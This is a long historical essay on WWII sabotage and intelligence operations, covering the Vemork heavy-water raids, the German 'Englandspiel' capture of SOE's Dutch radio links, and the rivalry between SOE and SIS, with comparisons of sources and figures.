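Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian scientist who had helped plan the heavy-water plant before the war and later escaped to Britain, proposed a raid. The British decided to attack in July 1942, according to *Audacious Raids* (Desplat, 2020), a talk based on SOE's files. SOE sent an advance party of four Norwegians, code-named Grouse, to find a landing ground for British gliders and guide the soldiers to the plant.

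Helberg (1947), a member of this party, describes its experience in *The Vemork Action*. They parachuted in on 18 October 1942, at the third attempt, and landed among boulders 15 kilometres west of the intended drop zone. Only their leader, Jens Anton Poulsson, knew the real task. The others thought they had come to train resisters. They spent more than a fortnight moving 300 kilograms of food, skis, weapons and radio equipment about 100 kilometres through wet snow, in two loads, going back for the second at each stage. Their radio battery was faulty, so Helberg went down to see Torstein Skinnarland, who guarded a nearby dam. Skinnarland got them a new battery and food, and told them what he knew about the plant.

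On 19 November two bombers left Scotland for Operation Freshman, each towing a glider with 15 British soldiers and two pilots. The planners thought 12 to 15 men could do the job and sent twice as many in case one glider was lost. One bomber came close enough for Grouse's Eureka beacon to detect it, but cloud hid the lights on the ground. Both gliders and the other bomber crashed in southern Norway. The Germans executed the survivors, and 41 men died in all. The Germans also learned the target from maps they found in a glider. They laid mines at Vemork, installed floodlights, doubled the sentries and searched every house in Rjukan.

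The four Norwegians, now renamed Swallow, hid in a hunting cabin for three months. The Germans came looking for Torstein's brother Einar, whom SOE had sent back in April to report on the area, and arrested Torstein instead. The party could still radio London, but without Torstein they had little to eat. For two weeks they lived on oats, sugar, a little margarine and moss dug from under the snow. On Christmas Eve Poulsson shot a reindeer, and for the next two months they ate almost nothing but reindeer, including the stomachs and their contents to ward off scurvy.

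Six more Norwegians, led by Joachim Rønneberg and code-named Gunnerside, parachuted in on 16 February 1943. A storm kept them from reaching Swallow until the 23rd. The Germans guarded the bridge to the plant but not the deep gorge beneath it because they, like the party's contact at Vemork, thought nobody could cross there. Helberg went down alone in daylight and found a way to the frozen river and up the other side.

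On the night of 27 February the party crossed the gorge. Nine of the ten men took part. The Nuclear Museum also gives nine, but the company's account gives 12. The tenth man, Knut Haugland, hid with his radio so that London would hear the result even if the others died. The nine waited half an hour after the midnight change of guard, then cut through the fence. The doors were locked, but Rønneberg and another man crawled in through a cable tunnel that their briefing in London had described. Others broke a window.

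The men had practised on wooden models in England and cut the charges to size. Rønneberg shortened the fuses from two minutes to 30 seconds so he could stay close enough to check that they worked. A guard came out with a torch after the explosion, saw nothing and went back to bed. The attackers had worn British uniforms and left a British sub-machine-gun behind, hoping the Germans would not punish local people. This seems to have worked, since Waltham reports no injuries and no reprisals. Five of the men then skied about 500 kilometres to Sweden.

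The charges destroyed the cells and about 500 kilograms of heavy water, probably all that was still at the plant. According to a message sent from Stockholm soon afterwards, this was everything the plant had produced under the Germans. That cannot be right, because Vemork had been producing about 100 kilograms a month since the start of 1942 and the Germans had already taken some for experiments.

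### Bombers and a ferry

The Allies expected the damage to stop production for eight to twelve months, but repairs went faster. Desplat finds that the plant was producing again by August 1943, which fits the company's statement that it restarted within six months. NOVA's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005), a television documentary, gives three months. At 100 kilograms of heavy water a month, a stoppage of three to six months would have deprived the Germans of 300 to 600 kilograms. The stock the saboteurs destroyed brings the total loss to 0.8 to 1.1 tons, about a fifth of what a reactor needed.

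SOE thought a second raid would be too risky. The British air staff doubted that bombing would work, since the plant was small, hills surrounded it and the vital equipment was in the basement. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted a massive air attack anyway. On 16 November 1943 about 140 American bombers attacked the plant, killing many local people. At least 600 of the 711 bombs they dropped missed. Swallow reported that Vemork was "completely destroyed", and the company agrees. But Waltham describes the damage to the electrolysis building as minimal, and according to NOVA the heavy-water plant was unharmed. The Germans still stopped making heavy water there. Waltham thinks they were mainly worried that more raids would interrupt the production of explosives at Vemork.

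The Germans decided to move the equipment and the remaining heavy water to Germany. In late January 1944 London radioed Einar Skinnarland, who was still hiding near the plant, to ask whether anyone could stop the shipment. NOVA's *See the Spy Messages* reproduces the telegram. The barrels of heavy water would have to cross Lake Tinn on the ferry *Hydro*, which also carried local passengers. The saboteurs told London they doubted the result would be worth the reprisals, adding that "we cannot decide how important the operation is". London replied that it was very important to destroy the heavy water, and hoped they could do it "without too great misfortune".

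Haukelid had stayed in Norway after Gunnerside. He and two local recruits boarded the ferry during the night with 8.5 kilograms of plastic explosive and timers made from alarm clocks. A watchman caught them, but they persuaded him not to stop them. They had chosen a Sunday because few people travelled then. The ferry sank in more than 400 metres of water on 20 February, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans. Most of the barrels held no more than one per cent heavy water, and the shipment contained the equivalent of about 500 kilograms of pure heavy water.

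### Could either half have managed alone?

| What the saboteurs needed | From Britain | From people in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to attack | Knowledge that heavy water could help to make a bomb | Reports that the Germans were increasing output |
| A way into the plant | Models to practise on | Sketches and photographs from Jomar Brun, who managed the heavy-water unit |
| A way to stay in touch | Radios and a listening station | A replacement battery and somewhere to recharge it |
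| A way to survive the winter | Skis, clothing and a few weeks' food | More food, cabins, and warnings about German patrols |
| The means to destroy the cells | Explosives and demolition training | None |

SOE taught the ten Norwegians to use explosives, but the group also relied on local knowledge. Poulsson had hunted reindeer in those mountains before the war. After the attack, some of the men wanted to climb straight up the valley side, but those who knew the area talked them out of it because it was too steep.

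Freshman came closest to a purely British raid, but it still relied on four Norwegians to light the landing ground and guide the soldiers. If the soldiers had reached the plant and destroyed it, they would have had to walk to Sweden in small groups, in winter and without skis. The five Norwegians who made that journey took about 18 days on skis. The American bombers needed no guides and ended production, but the bombing killed far more Norwegians than Gunnerside did.

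Resisters in Rjukan could hardly have attacked the plant by themselves. Even with Brun's drawings, they would have needed explosives and someone who knew how to use them. Knut Lier-Hansen, who helped to sink the ferry, told NOVA that his group had no idea what heavy water was, although the German interest in it made them suspicious. Sinking the ferry was closer to a home-grown operation, since it took one man trained by SOE, a couple of local recruits and some alarm clocks. But they would probably not have risked drowning their neighbours if London had not told them that the cargo mattered. London did not threaten to withhold anything, but they depended on it for direction because it knew what the heavy water was for and they had to take its word.

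The attack on Vemork required few supplies. Gunnerside's rucksacks and toboggans weighed about 220 kilograms, and Grouse had hauled another 300 across the plateau. The total was roughly half a ton, about as much as the heavy water they destroyed. Two successful flights delivered all ten men and their stores, whereas France received thousands of flights. The attack depended completely on SOE for transport, explosives and orders, but a sponsor with a training school and a couple of aircraft could have supplied it.

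But few targets are as easy to cripple with a small charge as 18 cells in one basement. To stop trains across a whole country, a movement would need people and explosives in hundreds of places. The weights also exclude the months of training, the two earlier flights that had to turn back with Grouse, and the 41 men who died in Freshman.

### Did the sabotage stop a German bomb?

The historian Mark Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, gives good reason to doubt the claim in Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* that the months of delay "may very well have prevented a German victory". In the winter of 1941–42, a year before Gunnerside, the German army asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army kept the research going in laboratories and did not start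 the industrial effort that a bomb required. Waltham counts at most 70 scientists on the project, of whom only 40 spent more than half their time on the reactor. *A daring raid*, Harris's (2016) review of Neal Bascomb's book about the saboteurs, calls their ultimate effect "rather limited".

Vemork's production rate also makes it hard to believe that Gunnerside prevented a bomb. At 100 kilograms a month from the start of 1942, the plant would not have made even four tons until the spring of 1945. The best case for the sabotage is that the Germans were building new equipment at Rjukan to raise output to a full reactor's worth every year. If that equipment had started up early in 1943 and nobody had attacked it, they might have had enough heavy water for a reactor in 1944. Instead, Walker writes, they had enough for only one or two large experiments at a time, and their last reactor design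 fell just short of a sustained chain reaction.

The raids, the bombing and the sinking of the ferry together may therefore have kept Germany from getting a working reactor. To build a weapon, Germany would still have had to run the reactor long enough to make plutonium and then extract it. The British could not have known in 1942 how far behind the Germans were, so they had good reason to attack Vemork. At the end of 1941 two German chemists proposed a heavy-water plant in Germany, which could have made the supply less vulnerable, but the army chose to rely on Norway because it was cheaper.

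## How German control of the Dutch radio link defeated SOE

In March 1942 the Germans arrested SOE's radio operator in the Netherlands and had him keep transmitting to London. For more than a year afterwards, London sent agents and weapons to fields where people working for the Germans held the signal lights. The Germans code-named the operation North Pole, and the Dutch call it the Englandspiel, or "England game". In Norway, the Germans never captured the Vemork saboteurs' radio, so the saboteurs could ask London whether destroying the heavy water was worth the reprisals and trust the reply.

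### The first captured radio

SIS had agents in the Netherlands before SOE did, and the Germans learned its ciphers first. On 31 August 1941 they caught the operator Hans Zomer while he was transmitting from a house in Bilthoven. Arrests around that time also gave them many enciphered messages, which a German sergeant used to work out the SIS system. SOE still depended on SIS for its ciphers, so the Germans also knew a good deal about SOE's messages. *Het England Spiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) confirms that the Germans used code material from SIS agents to set up the Englandspiel.

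Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr's head of counter-espionage in the Netherlands, and Joseph Schreieder, his counterpart in the Nazi security police, ran the operation and later wrote books about it. Their accounts differ on Willem van der Reyden, a radio operator whom the Germans arrested in February 1942. Giskes claimed that he had only heard about the arrest. Schreieder wrote that Giskes helped persuade van der Reyden to call London, which did not answer, and that van der Reyden gave away another operator's code and security check. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note that compares both books with German files, supports Schreieder's account because a German list records a promise to pardon van der Reyden. It concludes that Giskes lied to protect van der Reyden. If so, the Germans had already tried using a captured operator to contact London before they used the method on SOE.

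SOE's radio operator, Huub Lauwers, had parachuted into the Netherlands with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, in November 1941. A Dutch informer called Ridderhof got close enough to their circle to arrange transport and storage for two containers that London dropped on 28 February 1942. *The Game*, an amateur historian's chronology on englandspiel.eu, dates Lauwers's arrest, near the house in The Hague where he had been transmitting, to 6 March and Taconis's to 9 March.

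Lauwers later told a Dutch parliamentary inquiry that SOE's instructions allowed him to work for his captors to avoid torture, as long as he left out his security check, a deliberate mistake in every sixteenth letter. At two in the afternoon on 15 March, he sat down to transmit from a German police headquarters. According to Time's review of Giskes's book, the Germans were ready to jam the signal if he departed from their text. He sent the text without the agreed mistakes. London replied, and three days later told him to prepare a field for an important drop.

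SOE in London then announced a new agent but cancelled his drop, and Lauwers concluded that it had understood his warning. A few days later, however, it announced another agent. In the early hours of 28 March, the Germans set out a triangle of lights near Steenwijk. A bomber came down to 600 feet and dropped four containers and an agent, Nol Baatsen, whom the Germans arrested at once. Lauwers kept trying to warn London. He is said to have worked the letters CAU into the beginning of his messages and GHT into the end, but SOE took no notice.

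### How each captured agent supplied another radio

Seven more SOE agents landed over the next three weeks, and most evaded capture at first. One died on landing, and the Germans caught the other six between 28 April and 8 May. After that, SOE apparently had no free radio operator in the Netherlands who could contradict the captured ones.

London used the radios it trusted to arrange where and when the next agents would land, and the Germans waited for them there. If an arriving agent was a radio operator, he brought a set, a cipher and a transmission schedule. The Germans then ran his radio as a separate link, over which London could announce more agents. By November 1943 Giskes counted 11 such links.

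Eleven radios must have looked much safer to SOE than one. Suppose, for illustration, that the Germans had a 30 per cent chance of controlling any given link. If London had set up ten links independently, the chance that the Germans controlled all ten would be about six in a million. But if it had set up nine of them through the tenth, the chance would still be close to 30 per cent. London set up nearly all the Dutch links through other links, so their agreement with one another was very weak evidence that they were secure.

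In the spring of 1942 SOE and the Dutch authorities in London began working on the Plan for Holland, under which dozens of agents would organise a secret army to rise when the Allies invaded. Going by the dates on englandspiel.eu, German reception committees met about eight agents between late May and July 1942, 18 in September and October, and about 16 between February and May 1943. Nearly all of them belonged to SOE. The Germans sent messages describing the army these agents had come to organise, but most of it did not exist.

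Broadly, Giskes's unit handled the radio deception, while Schreieder's police made arrests, held the prisoners and ran informers. The most notorious informer, Anton van der Waals, approached agents and resisters, and the police then came for them. According to the CIA note, Giskes's book treats Schreieder shabbily, but in April 1944 Giskes's own unit described their cooperation as "ideal" and said the operation could not have lasted so long without it.

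The Germans also made sure that London received encouraging news by other routes.

| What London could learn | What the Germans had done |
|---|---|
| Dutch newspapers reported sabotage | Giskes had planted the articles |
| A barge blew up on the Maas at Rotterdam | They had filled it with junk and staged the explosion |
| British airmen got home through Spain | German agents had secretly escorted them |
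| An agent could not return to England as ordered | They had invented an accident |

### Agents, aircraft and arms

Becker and Becker count 51 SOE agents who fell into German hands. Time gives 54, of whom the Germans executed 47, although Giskes had promised that they would live. Another common count is 50 dead out of 54. Some totals may include people from other services, such as Trix Terwindt, who belonged to the British escape service MI9. Most of the dead were killed at Mauthausen concentration camp, which SOE learned only in June 1945.

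The Germans collected almost 200 drops. In under a year, they also shot down 12 RAF aircraft returning from SOE flights to the Netherlands.

The amount of arms the Germans captured is much less certain. The CIA note compares a summary that the Abwehr unit prepared in April 1944 with the figures in Schreieder's book. The unit counted 11,000 grenades and 59,000 cartridges, while Schreieder gave 2,000 grenades and 500,000 cartridges, so neither was simply exaggerating everything. At the 300 rounds per Sten that SOE packed in its standard loads for France, 59,000 cartridges would supply just under 200 guns, and 500,000 nearly 1,700. Giskes himself wrote of thousands of automatic firearms. If there were even 2,000, the lower figure would leave each with about one magazine. Schreieder's cartridge total is therefore easier to believe, but his other figures may still be wrong.

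Dutch people who had no part in the parachute drops also suffered. A court held van der Waals responsible for the arrest of 83 resisters. According to the German files, North Pole also enabled the Germans to round up a national committee led by the socialist Koos Vorrink, along with networks attached to it, in March 1943.

### The warnings London missed

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes. Operators in other countries were often tired, frightened or in a hurry, and made mistakes. Rouse (1998), reviewing Marks's memoir, reports that 20 per cent of the messages reaching SOE early in 1943 were unreadable. But Malcher (2021), in *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*, quotes Marks as saying "we had never received an indecipherable message from Holland" that was due to mistakes in coding.

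If one message in five goes wrong, the chance of 20 good ones in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent, and the chance of 50 is about one in 70,000. The true odds were less extreme, because some operators make fewer mistakes than others and a couple of careful ones could produce a long clean run. But SOE was hearing from several Dutch radios by then, and it was unlikely that every operator was so careful. Germans working at a desk, with nobody hunting them, had plenty of time to check their messages.

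Marks later described two further signs. In one exchange, an operator signed off with HH, for "Heil Hitler", as German signallers did, and the other end immediately answered HH. Marks also sent a Dutch agent a deliberately garbled message that no ordinary agent could have deciphered, and the agent responded to it. In January 1943 he reported that all or nearly all the agents in the Netherlands were probably in German hands. He was told not to discuss this with anyone, and the Dutch section kept sending people. His memoir appeared more than fifty years later, and he may have remembered his suspicions as clearer than they were. The missing mistakes are still a good argument, and SOE could have checked them against its own records.

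Aircrews noticed that they reached Dutch dropping grounds without trouble and came under fire only on the way home. Early in June 1943 the Air Ministry raised the alarm, and the RAF stopped SOE's flights to the Netherlands. On 23 June SIS received a report by telegram that the Germans had arrested eight SOE parachutists. SIS told the Dutch services, which told SOE. The inquiry that followed was mostly about whether the source of the telegram was reliable.

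At the end of August two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from their prison at Haaren. They reached Switzerland, and a telegram from Bern brought their news to London. Giskes had one of the captured radios report that the pair had gone over to the Germans. When they arrived in England in February 1944, the British put them in Brixton prison.

By then SOE had accepted that something was badly wrong, and its messages to the Dutch radios had become dull. Giskes ended the deception in April with a mocking message in which he complained, in poor English, that London was "trying to make business in Netherlands without our assistance". In his book he gives a much more elegant version and says that four radios sent it on 1 April. According to his memorandum of that month, one radio sent it on 1 April, another sent it on the 3rd, and a third got part of it through on the 4th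 before London refused further contact.

### Incompetence, wishful thinking or sacrifice?

In 1949 Leendert Donker, who chaired the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, asked the British how this could have happened. Ivo Mallet of the Foreign Office listed four possible explanations. There might have been treason, or a plan to wipe out the agents and their contacts. The British might have sacrificed agents to improve the reputation of Schreieder, whom they wanted to use as a double agent. Or SOE might have missed the signs through stupidity, laziness or carelessness, which Mallet thought the least improbable.

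The Foreign Office gave Donker excuses for SOE's neglect of the security checks. Bad reception had garbled many Dutch messages, so staff often could not tell whether a check was there. Agents found checks hard to understand and forgot them. SOE had also learned from experience in other countries not to treat a missing check as proof of capture.

The excuse about reception is weak in Lauwers's case. A message of 160 letters should have contained ten deliberate mistakes. Static can easily garble a letter, but it would hardly ever correct a deliberate mistake, let alone ten in message after message. The claim that agents forgot their checks is more plausible, since F section's operators in France also forgot theirs. But Lauwers told the inquiry that his instructors had put great stress on the check.

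The Foreign Office also admitted that people who run secret operations are reluctant to believe that their own agent is in enemy hands. Van der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, thinks psychologists would use the term "tunnel vision" for what others see as stupidity. He says SOE's other sections were also slow to notice when radios had been captured.

SOE had another reason to believe good news from the Netherlands. Its survival as a separate service was at stake twice during the war, and the RAF doubted that sabotage was a better use of its aircraft than bombing. Van der Mandele reckons that until March 1943, apart from the Dutch network and Churchill's enthusiasm, SOE's only strong arguments for its survival were its secret armies in France and the attack on Vemork. Officers who admitted that the Germans ran the Dutch network would have given SOE's opponents a strong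 argument against it. When the news from Bern arrived, the military leadership reopened the question of SOE's future, and the service only just survived. Staff therefore had reason to fear admitting the truth, though this does not prove that anyone deliberately hid it.

The evidence for treason is much weaker. Suspicion fell on Seymour Bingham, who headed the Dutch section for part of this period. It began when Schreieder told prisoners that a traitor called Bingham worked in London. After the war, Schreieder said he had made this up to break their resistance.

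Wolters (2003) makes a more careful case for deliberate sacrifice in a doctoral thesis, *Dossier Nordpol. Het Englandspiel onder de loep*. As Becker and Becker summarise it, SIS and the committee that ran Britain's double agents learned of Lauwers's arrest and decided to play along without telling SOE's Dutch section. In this account, they wanted to keep German troops in the west, away from the Russian front, and later to suggest a landing near Calais. London certainly ran similar deceptions elsewhere, and the theory would explain why it ignored so many warnings.

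Becker and Becker reply that no established fact supports the deception theory. It also fits badly with the warning of June 1943, when SIS passed on news that would have ended its own deception. The Germans also arrested almost all the agents SIS landed in the Netherlands between late 1941 and mid-1942. The website englandspiel.eu argues that London must have decided to play along in late March 1942, because it sent Baatsen after Lauwers had left out his security checks. But London would have been just as likely to send him if a clerk had ignored the missing checks.

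Some doubt remains because the records are poor. SOE's archives had largely disappeared by 1949, through clear-outs and a fire. The Foreign Office chose the British witnesses whom Donker met, and allowed them to withhold information. In 1950 his inquiry found serious errors but no treason, while the British preferred to call them errors of judgement. Foot, who later wrote a history of SOE in the Low Countries, attributed the German success to sound police work, helped by Anglo-Dutch incompetence in London. His explanation fits the evidence best, if incompetence includes a strong wish to believe that the Plan for Holland was working.

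### What the Dutch resistance lost

The Netherlands had hardly any secret army for the Englandspiel to destroy. *Of Market-Garden and Melanie* (Bentley, 1997) lists several other reasons why armed resistance grew slowly. The country had no mountains or large forests for a maquis to hide in. The Germans could watch its roads and bridges, and some Dutch people sympathised with them or informed on their neighbours.

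Resistance grew anyway, and by the middle of 1944 there were four main organisations. The largest task, hiding people and finding them ration coupons, did not need parachuted arms. The KP, which carried out sabotage, had an estimated 550 members, though Bentley thinks that figure is too low. The Council of Resistance had several thousand members and was demanding arms and ammunition. In Nijmegen, an engineering professor made explosives at home and taught people to shoot in his basement. In Eindhoven, a group of 80 to 100 young people got weapons from a KP leader in Rotterdam and raided the small German garrison at the local airport on 5 September 1944.

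These groups did not need SOE to exist, but many of their members lacked weapons that the Germans had in store. If Giskes was right that his unit had collected thousands of automatic firearms, it had enough to give every known member of the KP several. Even with a genuine radio link, the Dutch might not have received or kept them all, since London might have sent fewer and the police would have found some of the arms dumps.

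Trust was also hard to restore. Some Dutch officials in London refused to work with SOE until Prince Bernhard ordered them to. Under new leadership, SOE resumed operations in 1944 and sent in 25 two-man sabotage teams, about as many agents as the Germans had captured. Agents who had landed "blind" since June 1943, with nobody to meet them, had mostly stayed free. So agents could avoid capture in the Netherlands as long as London did not reveal their landing sites to the Germans.

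British suspicion extended to people who had never worked with SOE. In September 1944 Allied airborne troops tried to seize a chain of bridges as far north as Arnhem. The British 1st Airborne Division, which landed there, had orders not to cooperate with the resistance. The division's communications were poor, and local people could have helped it to communicate and told it where German troops were. Dutch groups already passed information by telephone, including on lines inside the Philips factory at Eindhoven. Better information might have saved some lives, but the division would still have been short of tanks and ammunition.

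The order was understandable after two years of false messages, but German control of SOE's radios did not mean that the Germans controlled every resister near Arnhem. Allied planners considered the Council of Resistance secure. They suspected that the Germans had penetrated the Order of Service, an organisation of former officers and officials, but expected most of its cells to be loyal. OSS was more willing to use Dutch contacts, and planned a mission called Melanie to pass on information from their networks. But the Dutch intelligence section of OSS had consisted of one lieutenant in May 1944, and an advance team was not due to leave until early September.

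### PROSPER and the radio games in France

The Germans also used captured radios in France, especially after they broke F section's PROSPER circuit in June 1943. Coldspur's *The Fall of PROSPER* describes how Henri Déricourt, whom SOE had parachuted back into France that January to organise its flights, was soon informing the Germans about its operations. The Germans captured the circuit's leader, Francis Suttill, and his radio operator, Gilbert Norman, and later executed both.

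A writer has accused the British of deliberate sacrifice here too. Patrick Marnham argues that Claude Dansey of SIS helped to betray PROSPER so that the Germans would expect an invasion in 1943. Nigel Perrin, who has written about SOE, found hardly any solid evidence in Marnham's book. Coldspur is more sympathetic but complains that Marnham never properly explains why the deception required so many deaths.

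F section dropped 18 agents to the Germans in France, fewer than half the number dropped that way in the Netherlands, although SOE's effort in France was far bigger. F section and RF section had separate networks in France, so while the Germans imitated some operators, others could go on arranging genuine drops. London could also send someone to investigate the arrests. Nicolas Bodington, an F section staff officer, went to Paris to do so in July 1943 and came back, though Déricourt's treachery continued after his visit.

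A movement that reaches its only sponsor through one channel is vulnerable if the enemy captures that channel, and extra radios do not help if the sponsor sets them up through it. The Dutch government in London supplied recruits and addresses, but it could not act as a check because the British did not show it the original telegrams. The Dutch needed a route that did not depend on Lauwers's radio. George Dessing, an SOE agent who had landed a week before Lauwers's arrest, stayed free and got out through Brussels, but he did not reach England until 2 September 1943, about three months after the last agents had dropped to a German reception committee.

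## The rivalry between SOE and SIS

By early 1944 the Dutch resistance could also reach London through SIS radio links. Mackenzie, SOE's in-house historian, calls these links extremely bad in his last volume, which is reproduced on englandspiel.eu. SIS wanted information from the Dutch, while SOE wanted to organise them to fight. A group that could reach only SIS might therefore have had nobody to ask for guns, even though it was in touch with the British government.

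SOE's sabotage work began inside SIS. In April 1938 Admiral Sir Hugh Sinclair, then head of SIS, borrowed Major Lawrence Grand from the War Office to study how Britain could attack an enemy from within. Grand's first report listed targets in Germany, from electricity supply to agriculture, and estimated the cost of research and preparations at £20,000. According to Mackenzie's *History of the Special Operations Executive*, people in SIS received it "with a combination of alarm and fascination" and advised extreme caution. Grand's section became Section D, which the government took from SIS in 1940 to help form SOE. The historian David Stafford thought SIS often behaved afterwards like "an embittered ex-spouse" (quoted in Woodward, 2025, *‘Amateur, dangerous and bogus’*).

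### Why sabotage made spying harder

Sabotage puts the police on alert, which endangers agents who are quietly counting ships or trains. The published edition of Mackenzie's history, which Woodward also quotes, describes SOE's work as "bound to attract hostile police in droves".

A hypothetical example shows how SOE's sabotage could harm SIS's intelligence work. SIS has a clerk in a French port who reports on submarines and runs a 2 per cent risk of arrest each month, so on average he will last 50 months. SOE then blows up a crane, extra police arrive, and the clerk's monthly risk rises to 10 per cent for three months. His expected time at work falls to about 39 months, so SIS loses 11 months of his reports. If SIS has five such informants in the port, it loses about four and a half years of reports. The sabotage might still be justified if the crane was loading torpedoes, but SOE would get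 the credit while SIS lost informants, so the two services were unlikely to agree on whether it was worthwhile.

SOE's Lieutenant L. Mulholland parachuted into the Netherlands in July 1944. By the autumn he, another agent and their radio operator had built up a point of contact in Rotterdam that Mackenzie considers extremely important. On 17 September, when the Arnhem landings began, London called for railway sabotage through both SIS and SOE channels. In Rotterdam, resisters sank three ships that the Germans could have used to block the harbour.

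The sabotage continued into October. The Germans killed people in reprisal and rounded up able-bodied men at random on the streets for deportation. One of these round-ups caught Mulholland by chance in November, and SOE lost its Rotterdam radio operator before the end of the year. An SIS agent on the same street would have been in the same danger, however discreet he was. It is less clear whether sabotage caused the round-ups, because the Germans had other reasons to remove men of fighting age with an Allied army so close.

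SOE then did roughly what SIS would have recommended. Supply flights stopped for a time at the end of November to prevent reprisals. SOE told its agents that their first duty was to survive until the spring, and that they should avoid the resistance unless contact was absolutely necessary. The two services' interests therefore sometimes coincided. A circuit hiding Sten guns for a future landing needed a quiet district as much as a spy did, and the conflict became acute only when someone carried out sabotage.

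SIS could argue that a report on troop movements was useful at once, whereas for most of the occupation no Allied army was near enough to exploit a wrecked railway before the Germans repaired it. A good source inside a port might also take years to replace. SOE could answer that an invading army would need hundreds of railway cuts in one night, and that nobody could recruit, train and arm enough saboteurs in a week. If SIS had kept every district quiet until June 1944, there would have been far fewer people to call on. SOE's agents also gathered intelligence, and by the end of the war SOE was producing more of it than SIS, particularly in the Far East, according to a historian whom Woodward cites.

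Both arguments are sound, and which service was right depended on the date and the target. Attacking Vemork in February 1943 made sense because heavy water mattered long before any landing. Blowing up an ordinary French signal box that month would have achieved much less and might have led to just as many arrests.

### What SIS controlled

For nearly two years SOE could not send messages to its own agents without SIS, which supplied its ciphers and carried all its radio traffic through Section VIII. Gregory notes in an article on SOE's communications that supplies depended on this link. Resisters who relied on SOE for arms therefore relied on SIS as well, though most of them almost certainly did not know it.

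By the end of 1941 the arrangement was inadequate, because SOE needed a different kind of service and would soon need far more of it. SOE appointed its own chief signals officer in February 1942. A month later, according to Mackenzie, the head of SIS "unexpectedly agreed" to SOE's independence in signals. SOE could now make its own radios, train its own operators and invent its own ciphers. According to the website campx.ca, its signals directorate gained full powers on 1 June 1942.

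SOE's first station, at Grendon in Buckinghamshire, began transmitting that month with 12 channels. By January 1944 Grendon and nearby Poundon had 108 between them, including 36 at a station the Americans had built and largely staffed. At the peak they handled over 300,000 cipher groups a week. SIS would have struggled to carry that much traffic for SOE even if the two services had been on good terms.

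SOE's independence from SIS came too late to help in the Netherlands, where the Germans had learned a good deal about SOE's ciphers by working out those of SIS. Sir Stewart Menzies, who succeeded Sinclair as head of SIS, reportedly called SOE "amateur, dangerous and bogus", although his own service had contributed to the danger in the Netherlands.

SIS also had first claim on boats where both services wanted them. Woodward reports that it banned SOE from sea operations in the Bay of Biscay to prevent interference with its own work. This closed an obvious route to western France when SOE had very few aircraft. The ban is probably only part of the reason so little reached France by sea, since a small boat landing at night on a guarded coast could not have carried much anyway.

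The two services also had to share the few aircraft that the RAF would spare from bombing Germany. Late in 1943 supply parachutes were short as well, and SOE was competing for them with the airborne forces and others. SIS was one of SOE's several rivals, but a persistent one. In February 1944 Claude Dansey of SIS was still trying to get SOE's flights cut.

From September 1944 to April 1945 aircraft flew 468 sorties to the Netherlands, of which 229 succeeded. By Mackenzie's figures they carried 4,634 containers for SOE and 137 for SIS, or about 34 to one. But containers are a poor measure of which service won the argument over flights. A spy's radio, batteries and money took up little room, yet dropping one spy took as much of a moonlit night as dropping 15 containers of Stens. The figures also come from a time when the Allies had far more aircraft, so they do not show how the two services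 shared flights in 1942, when flights were hardest to get.

### Attempts to break up SOE

Foot wrote that SIS "would quietly have strangled the newcomer in the cradle" if it had had the chance. SIS had plenty of allies against SOE. By early 1943, according to Coldspur, the Foreign Office objected to SOE's political initiatives, the army doubted its discipline, and MI5, the British security service, thought it careless. The chiefs of staff never really understood what SOE did.

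Lord Selborne, who had taken over from Dalton as SOE's minister in February 1942, tried to placate these departments by agreeing with them on who was responsible for what. This seemed to work until mid-1943. In September, the Foreign Office and the military in the Middle East agreed to end SOE's independence there. SOE believed its future everywhere was at stake. Its head, Sir Charles Hambro, resigned that month and Gubbins took over.

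In London the quarrel became mixed up with Bomber Command's demands for aircraft and, that winter, with the news that the Germans had been running SOE's Dutch network. Mackenzie dates a separate crisis involving the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the intelligence chiefs met, to December 1943 and January 1944. History Commons describes a file on the two services that contains letters about a committee to coordinate them and a report recommending that they merge.

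Mackenzie calls the Dutch evidence "irrelevant but shocking". It was surely relevant to whether SOE could be trusted with agents' lives, but less relevant to whether anybody else could do its job, and SOE survived because nobody else could. By January 1944 the landing in France was a few months away. Selborne stood firm and Churchill supported him, but Mackenzie also stresses that SOE's opponents had no replacement for it. Neither the Foreign Office nor the War Office could have taken over its contacts without becoming a very different sort of department.

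SIS was better placed than either, since it already ran agents. But the head of a merged service would have had to keep choosing between sabotaging a railway and watching it for intelligence, and someone from SIS would probably have chosen intelligence. The resistance would then have had fewer arms. As it was, SOE's recorded strength rose from 8,911 in mid-December 1943 to 11,752 at the end of April 1944, although some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping.

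In 1945 SOE could no longer argue that it was needed to prepare for a landing. SIS and the Foreign Office both wanted to be rid of it, and it closed at the end of the year. Woodward reports that SIS then took on about 280 of SOE's agents and some of SOE's training and research staff.

### Several voices in London

For people in occupied countries, "London" therefore meant several separate sponsors. By 1944 the Dutch government in exile had one office for secret intelligence and another for special operations, and the general who ran the second had no authority over the first. In France, SOE alone had F section, RF section, an escape section and a section for Poles. One of these might want a railwayman at a busy junction as a saboteur, while SIS might want him as a spy. If he agreed to work for both, an arrest in either network could lead the police to the other.

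A group could also be refused support for reasons unrelated to its merits. It might operate in a district that SIS wanted to keep quiet, or have contacted a service that did not supply guns. Borrowing another network's radio was risky, as Pierre de Vomécourt found when he turned to the Polish intelligence network.

The divisions in London sometimes helped resisters, too. Michel Brault and Emmanuel d'Astier had got round the RAF's reluctance by going to Churchill. A movement with allies in several offices was harder for any one office to control. Separate networks also gave London a way to check the reports it received. SIS passed on the news of the Dutch arrests in June 1943. A single service with a single set of ciphers might have taken even longer to find out. The check would have worked much better if the two services had trusted each other enough to compare reports earlier.

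It is hard to say how many people died because of the rivalry. The file that History Commons describes includes a report by SOE on the damage SIS had done by failing to cooperate, such as the loss of intelligence agents in Denmark. SOE wrote it as part of the quarrel, so it is hardly neutral. Mackenzie is not neutral either, as he relied mainly on SOE's papers and disclaims any authority on other departments. According to a review of his book in The Spectator (2001), SIS later controlled access to those papers and removed some it still considered sensitive. The surviving record may therefore omit some of the worst incidents, or some of SIS's best answers to SOE's complaints.

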